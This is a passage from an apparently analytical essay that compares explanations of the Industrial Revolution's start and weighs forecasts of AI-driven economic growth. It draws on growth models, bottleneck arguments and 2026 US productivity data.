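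Desmet and colleagues report that their calibrated model correctly dates both the Industrial Revolution and Europe's lead over China, though, like Delventhal, they knew the dates in advance. Hargreaves's career fits their account better than it fits the one about property. After the attacks in Lancashire, he moved to Nottingham, found a new partner and built a mill.

### Does growth need a trigger?

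Most of these accounts identify a trigger for growth, but Kelly's 2001 model of linked inventions suggests growth may have had no special trigger. In the model, people move from simple goods to more complex ones, and each new good may or may not lead to others.

A simplified version shows why the chance of success matters so much. Suppose each invention suggests two more, and each of those works with probability p. An invention has 2p successors on average, so the critical value is p = 0.5. If p is 0.45, a hundred inventions lead to 90 more, then 81, and only about 35 after ten rounds. If p is 0.55, they lead to about 260 after ten rounds, and the number keeps growing.

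Even at p = 0.55, a chain that starts from one invention has only a one-in-three chance of lasting forever, but with ten separate chains, the chance that at least one lasts is 98 per cent. Kelly proves that innovation in his network is certain to continue above the critical probability.

This would explain why history has so many short bursts of growth, which began like the Industrial Revolution but had too low a chance of continuing. It also means the last small push need not have been important in itself. Cheaper books, a new canal or a weaker guild could each have raised p from 0.49 to 0.51. But nobody has measured p for any period, so a historian can always say that it was too low before 1780 and high enough afterwards.

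### Which explanations conflict?

| Account | Variable | Critical value | Mechanism | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Population, through the speed of technical change | Speed at which schooling pays | Schooling and progress raise each other | Most schooling came after growth began |
| Hansen and Prescott | Productivity of factories | Level at which factories make a profit | Production moves off the land | Nobody can measure an unused technology |
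| Allen | Wages relative to the price of machines | About 223 days' wages for a jenny | Machines replace expensive labour | Disputed wages and working hours |
| Pomeranz | Land for food, fuel and fibre | Demand exceeds what the land can grow | Coal and colonies remove the limit | Explains why growth lasted, not why it began |
| Institutional accounts | Security of property | None needed | Safer returns encourage investment | Growth came about ninety years later |
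| Goodfriend and McDermott | Population and specialisation | Level at which innovation becomes possible | Learning replaces population as the source of growth | China had large markets |
| Desmet and colleagues | Competition between towns | Bans cost craftsmen more than machines do | Guilds stop resisting | Calibrated to known dates |
| Kelly | Chance that one invention leads to another | A critical probability | Chains of invention stop dying out | Nobody has measured the probability |

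Many of these explanations can be true at the same time. Wider markets could have weakened the guilds, coal could have kept fuel cheap while machines spread, and schooling could have sustained growth after 1850. Kelly's model can include nearly all of them as factors that raised the chance of the next invention.

Allen's explanation conflicts with Hansen and Prescott's over the effect of wages. In Allen's formula, a higher wage makes the machine more attractive. In Hansen and Prescott's condition, a higher wage raises the productivity factories need to be profitable, if the cost of capital stays the same. The effects differ because Allen's spinning jenny saves labour, while Hansen and Prescott's factory saves land.

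Allen's explanation also conflicts with the institutional ones, since he argues that French spinners would have rejected the spinning jenny whatever their laws or culture. If Hansen and Prescott are right that the transition was inevitable, coal and colonies can only have changed when and where it happened. Pomeranz, however, thought Europe could have run into the same limits as China.

The British case can't settle these disagreements, however well historians document it. Suppose one theory gave Britain an 80 per cent chance of industrialising first and another gave it 40 per cent. If we thought the two theories equally likely beforehand, seeing Britain go first would only move the odds to two to one in favour of the first. The actual evidence is weaker, because every author already knew that Britain went first and built a theory that gives it a high chance. Britain also had costly labour,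 cheap coal, a strong Parliament and new canals at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Later industrialisers are not independent cases, since they could copy British machines. Mokyr and Voth allow that the first country "may simply have been lucky".

Smaller comparisons within the period can better distinguish between these explanations, because each machine and each district provides a separate test. If Allen is right, French spinners should have mechanised once machines became cheap enough relative to wages, whereas they should have waited for reform if laws and guilds were the obstacle. Unfortunately, the two changes came close together in France, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart. The revolutionaries abolished the guilds in 1791, and by then large workshop jennies, which spun more cheaply, had already replaced the cottage jenny in England.

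## If machines can do most mental work, what limits growth next?

Allen's calculation for the spinning jenny depended on the cost of labour in a single trade. Hanson made a broader claim in a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, calling human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy". About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, and he thought much of the rest is payment for work that people did earlier. A machine that could stand in for people would therefore help almost everywhere, while a breakthrough in farming, mining, energy, transport or construction can't do much for the whole economy because each is a small part of it.

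### The plateau

Machines had replaced people for centuries without setting off explosive growth, and Hanson explained this by comparing human work to a landscape that is slowly flooding. The tasks people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground. The tasks machines do best are under water, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or better. When a task floods, the people who did it lose work, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. For example, mass production of cars in the 1920s lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of car designers.

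Hanson then imagined machines reaching a point where a vast range of human jobs are about equally hard for them. A small further improvement would let machines do all of those jobs.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each taking the same amount of work. Machines of ability 20 can do 20 of them, another 70 tasks need an ability between 50 and 52, and the last ten need an ability of 90. Machine ability rises by one point a year. For almost thirty years after reaching 20, the machines can do no new tasks. Then, in three years, they go from doing 20 tasks to 90. If every task is necessary, machine work is free, and people can change jobs, then output rises eightfold in those three years, because each unit of output needs a tenth of the original human work instead of four-fifths. After that, output stays the same for nearly four decades, until the machines reach 90.

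The plateau therefore explains how steady progress could cause a sudden jump, but not why growth would stay fast afterwards. Hanson gave three reasons why it would, none of which requires machines cleverer than people. Factories can make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a machine worker would fall just as fast. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on computers, which would then improve faster.

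The weak point is the assumption of a plateau, a wide range of tasks that are about equally hard for machines. Hanson expected one if the cheapest smart machines were working copies of human brains, since these would struggle with the same tasks as people. The AI systems of 2026 are very different. They solve famous mathematical problems but still fall short of an employee's standard on much office work. There may be small plateaus, such as the software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes that Fithian found almost equally hard for AI, but machines with such uneven abilities would automate some parts of the economy before others.

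### Impatience and wealth

Ten years earlier, Hanson had doubted that any single technology could make the economy explode. His 1998 model starts from investors instead of machines. People prefer to consume now, so they invest only if the return makes up for waiting. His equations combine to give

growth = s(p − n) / (i − s)

Here growth is the yearly rise in the world's total consumption, and s is the share of capital that people use to make more capital. The rate at which people discount the future, p, is 3 per cent a year, and population growth, n, is 1.4 per cent. The last quantity, i, is the share of an investment's benefits that goes to the investor rather than to others, such as rivals who copy an invention. Hanson set it at a half, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

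| Share of capital making more capital (s) | Total return on the worst project people fund | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (Hanson's figure for 1995) | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

In the slow mode, shown at the top of the table, better technology mostly leads people to invest more. Hanson estimates that s rose from 7 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1995, while the return on the worst project rose only from 6 to 10 per cent. As s approaches one half, it can hardly rise further, so better technology raises the return instead, and growth rises with it. In this fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. If the trend in s continues, the shift to the fast mode would come around 2150.

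In the model, the critical value is the point where s equals i. Nobody has measured i, and Hanson called this ignorance a cause for concern.

A technology could bring the change forward only by raising the return on the worst investment anyone makes. Free electricity generation would not be enough, since Hanson thought most of the price of electricity pays for moving it. A substitute for human labour might be enough, because nearly every project needs people. The 2008 article can therefore be read as an answer to the 1998 paper. But the 1998 paper also lists land, raw materials, energy and regulatory approval as possible bottlenecks, and cheaper thinking does not directly supply any of these.

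### The last tenth of the work

How much the remaining bottlenecks limit growth depends on whether anything can replace them. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and machines take over nine of them at no cost. The last hour still needs a person, who works no faster than before. Once the whole workforce has moved to that last task, it can make ten times as much as before, but better machines can't raise output further as long as the task needs a person.

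Most of the gain comes early. If the machines do the nine hours of work ten times as fast as people, the product takes 1.9 hours and output rises about fivefold. At a hundred times as fast, output rises about ninefold. But output doesn't rise at all if the other workers can't learn the last task.

This example assumes fixed proportions, in which every product needs its full hour of human work. Economists measure how far inputs can replace each other by the **elasticity of substitution**, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. With fixed proportions, this elasticity is zero. If it is above zero, producers can use less of the scarce input. A hospital with too few nurses might use more sensors for each nurse. The table gives the ceiling on output when nine-tenths of the work becomes free, using the standard constant-elasticity formula.

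| Elasticity of substitution | If workers can't move | If everyone moves to the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) built a growth model in which the outcome depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs is above or below 1. If it is above 1, the inputs replace each other easily, and producers shift towards the one that improves fastest. Computers then take a growing share of production, and because computers help to produce more computers, growth keeps rising. If it is below 1, better computers eventually become "irrelevant to the economy", because nearly all spending goes on whatever is still scarce.

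Nordhaus simulated the first case with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages rise too, by 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, develop the opposite case. They start with a simple model by Joseph Zeira in which the elasticity is exactly 1. Long-run growth per person then equals g/(1 − α), where g is the rate at which technology improves and α is the share of tasks that machines do. With g at 1.2 per cent, growth is 2 per cent a year when machines do 40 per cent of the tasks and 12 per cent when they do 90 per cent. Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century, but growth did not rise in this way.

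Aghion and his co-authors explain the steadiness of growth by Baumol's cost disease. Farming became so productive that it shrank to a small part of the economy, while spending moved to services that hardly improved. They conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Growth could therefore stay steady even with almost complete automation. The same reasoning applies to research, where a few steps that machines can't speed up could prevent an intelligence explosion. AI might even slow growth if some of those steps need human researchers and rivals can copy their results so quickly that nobody pays for the research.

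### Is the elasticity above 1?

Nobody knows what would limit growth next. Nordhaus found that the overall elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is close to 1, but the data can't show whether it is above or below 1. For information technology alone, the evidence pointed to a figure above 1, although the figure for computers and other equipment may have fallen below 1 after 2000. These estimates also describe a time when machines did a limited set of tasks, so they may not hold once machines can do most tasks.

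Nordhaus therefore looked for side effects of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. Four of his six tests were negative or ambiguous. For example, US productivity growth had slowed since the 1950s. The other two were positive, because capital's share of income was rising and so was information technology's share of capital. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. That share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent in about 2100.

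Newer figures barely change this date. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour's share of output outside farming was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. At Nordhaus's rate, the remaining share, now 47.3 per cent, would reach 80 per cent in the mid-2090s. But a straight line is a poor way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate, so the test is better at showing that the singularity hasn't arrived than at predicting when it will.

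### Five per cent or fifteen?

Economists and AI researchers now largely agree about what AI can do, but they disagree about how much growth it will bring. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They still regard growth above 10 per cent a year as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They quote much higher figures from people close to the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economies that double.

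Moll and Imas accept that nothing in growth theory rules this out, and that a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce it. They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to be true at the same time:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending on the things that machines make, instead of on personal services or scarce physical goods.
3. Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
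4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

They also ask readers to think about how rich they expect to be before working out a growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and being ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which they acquired during slow growth. Few people in 1900 would have guessed that the world economy would grow 37-fold in a century.

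Even with a bottleneck, growth can be fast or slow, depending on the speed of automation. In the earlier example, the last tenth of the work keeps people from becoming more than ten times as rich. If the economy reaches that ceiling in 15 years, it grows by an average of 16.6 per cent a year. If it takes 50 years, it grows by 4.7 per cent a year.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, reaches double-digit growth in this way. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which makes bottlenecks severe, and allows AI to affect only office and professional work. It describes three scenarios without saying how likely each is.

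| Scenario | US output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Faster research contributes very little, because physical tasks still hold research back. A short burst of double-digit growth therefore does not strictly require the fifth condition that Moll and Imas list, though growth would probably need it to stay that high. Korinek and colleagues also leave two other problems on the list out of their model, a shortage of buyers and cyberattacks.

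Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI workers could sustain much faster growth by restoring the loop that drove Kremer's model of history. Extra output could pay for more AI workers, who would also have ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, a result that surprised the researchers. Even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating 30 per cent of the work lets the same workforce move to the remaining tasks and produce 43 per cent more. An economy that made this change in two years would grow by nearly 20 per cent a year.

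*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by the physicist Damon Binder, argues that if machines did all the work, including physical work, growth would be limited by how fast machines and factories could make more machines and factories. Binder calculated this speed from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Using current US production methods, a fully automated economy that concentrated on copying itself could double in about a year. In Ord's terms, the time it takes to copy a factory sets a minimum generation time, so growth would be very fast but finite. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is a fair caveat, because the calculation assumes that the hardest step, automating all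 physical work, has already happened.

Other economists expect even less than Moll and Imas do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Jones also helped to write the Anthropic scenarios, so economists with similar models can reach very different numbers by assuming a different pace of automation. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that companies' spending on AI implies expected long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year and between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra growth in total by 2030, a range that includes nearly every forecast.

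Some of those involved have bet on the outcome. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will rise by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak so that a recovery from a slump doesn't count. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. If the winners take the losers' money, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 per cent. The bet doesn't separate the two forecasts very well, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12 per cent a year, which would be astonishing.

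### Will people buy enough computation?

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin approaches the question through demand, examining how total spending on computation changes as its price falls. If the price falls by nine-tenths and people buy five times as much, spending halves. If they buy ten times as much, it stays the same, and if they buy twenty times as much, it doubles. For decades, demand has responded much as it does in the second case, so information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy.

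Quiggin expects AI to grow fast enough to take over the economy if superintelligent systems arrive. If they don't arrive, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unchanged. In that case, investors will lose most of what they have put into data centres. In November 2026 he thought the second outcome was "a bit more plausible", partly because spending on AI models seemed to have levelled off.

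Spending is a better guide to investors' profits than to growth. Cheap computation could do a great deal of good while earning its sellers little, as cheap food does. But spending, Quiggin's measure, is easier to track than Nordhaus's elasticity because companies report their sales every quarter. Quiggin also gave an early example of uneven progress. In 2005, when anyone could download shelves of books in minutes, he waited six weeks in Australia for a book from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to arrive by steamship.

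### Jack Clark at the IMF

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". In the lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He notes that over the past half-century each new idea has taken more and more researchers, and thinks AI is about to reverse this. His evidence includes AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, viruses designed with AI, and systems that operate laboratory equipment. Anthropic's researchers also produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

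The newest economic figures show no comparable change. The table uses data from BLS and from *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) by BEA, the agency that measures US output. The long-run average for output is from Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), and the world figures are IMF estimates reported in Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

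| Measure | Latest | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US output, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.1% average since 1947 |
| US output per hour, change over the past year | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| US output per hour since late 2019 | 2.3% a year | 1.5% a year, 2007–2019 |
| US hours worked, third quarter of 2026 | No change | 0.4% a year since late 2019 |
| World output, 2026 forecast | 3.1% | 3.5% in 2025 |

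US output grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is an unreliable guide to the trend. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports growth of 4 per cent in the spring of 2025 and 0.2 per cent at the end of that year. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the largest increase since 2020, but the first estimate, published a month earlier, was only 3.6 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Over a full year, productivity has grown at about its long-run average, and more slowly than in the decade after 1995.

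These figures also include some of the AI boom's spending on construction and equipment, before anyone has used the machines. Econbrowser notes that American companies bought much of that equipment abroad, which reduces its contribution to US output. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that official figures can overstate AI's immediate effect by counting the huge investments, while understating the benefits that spread to other industries.

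Employment data give Clark little more support. Vinge suggested that lasting technological unemployment would be a sign of an approaching singularity, but Americans worked as many hours in the third quarter as in the second. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effect on the labour market so far as relatively muted. The record low in labour's share of output is consistent with machines taking over work, but the share could also fall for other reasons.

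These figures rule out the claim that AI has already changed the rate of economic growth. They are weaker evidence against Clark's claim, which is about science and mostly about the coming years. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, almost all the change comes after 2027, so an economy on that path would look fairly ordinary today. But Clark gave striking examples without offering a measure of the pace of science as a whole. His only figure for speed, the tenfold rise in code, comes from an AI company, and Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry generalize from their own surroundings to everyone else's.

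### Candidates for the next limit

| Possible limit | A measured fact |
|---|---|
| Energy | The IMF's forecasts assume that oil averages $96 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% more than in 2025 |
| Chips | The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 |
| Experiments | The standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats lasts two years |
| Physical work | US manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the past year |
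| Human approval | US regulators aim to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application |

Energy is the only one of these that clearly slowed the world economy in 2026, and the cause was a war that interrupted oil and gas shipments. In IANS's *AI boom gives global growth lift*, an IMF spokeswoman described the energy shortage and the AI boom as pulling the world economy in opposite directions. World growth fell, so on the IMF's figures the shortage outweighed the boom. Over longer periods, energy may be less of an obstacle to computing itself. Nordhaus calculated that a desktop computer used roughly a ten-trillionth as much energy per operation as the ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

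Chips may limit AI companies in any given year, but they probably won't limit the whole economy in the long run, because few inputs have ever grown as fast as computing power. Physical work is much more likely to. Output per hour in American factories has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019, and the models Korinek and colleagues use treat builders and electricians as workers whom AI doesn't replace. Capable robots would change this, and Binder's self-copying factories would then become the limit.

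How much experiments limit growth also depends on whether computation can substitute for them. If a program could predict which chemicals cause cancer, researchers wouldn't need to wait for the results of tests on rats. Where predictions aren't good enough, generating a thousand times as many hypotheses would only leave more of them waiting to be tested.

Approval differs from the other bottlenecks because people decide how long it takes. The same drug regulators aim to decide in six months instead of ten when a medicine could significantly improve on existing treatments. Hanson listed regulatory approval among the bottlenecks in 1998, but by 2008 he expected fast machine minds to displace slow human committees. Whether governments allow that is a political question that can't be answered with a growth model.
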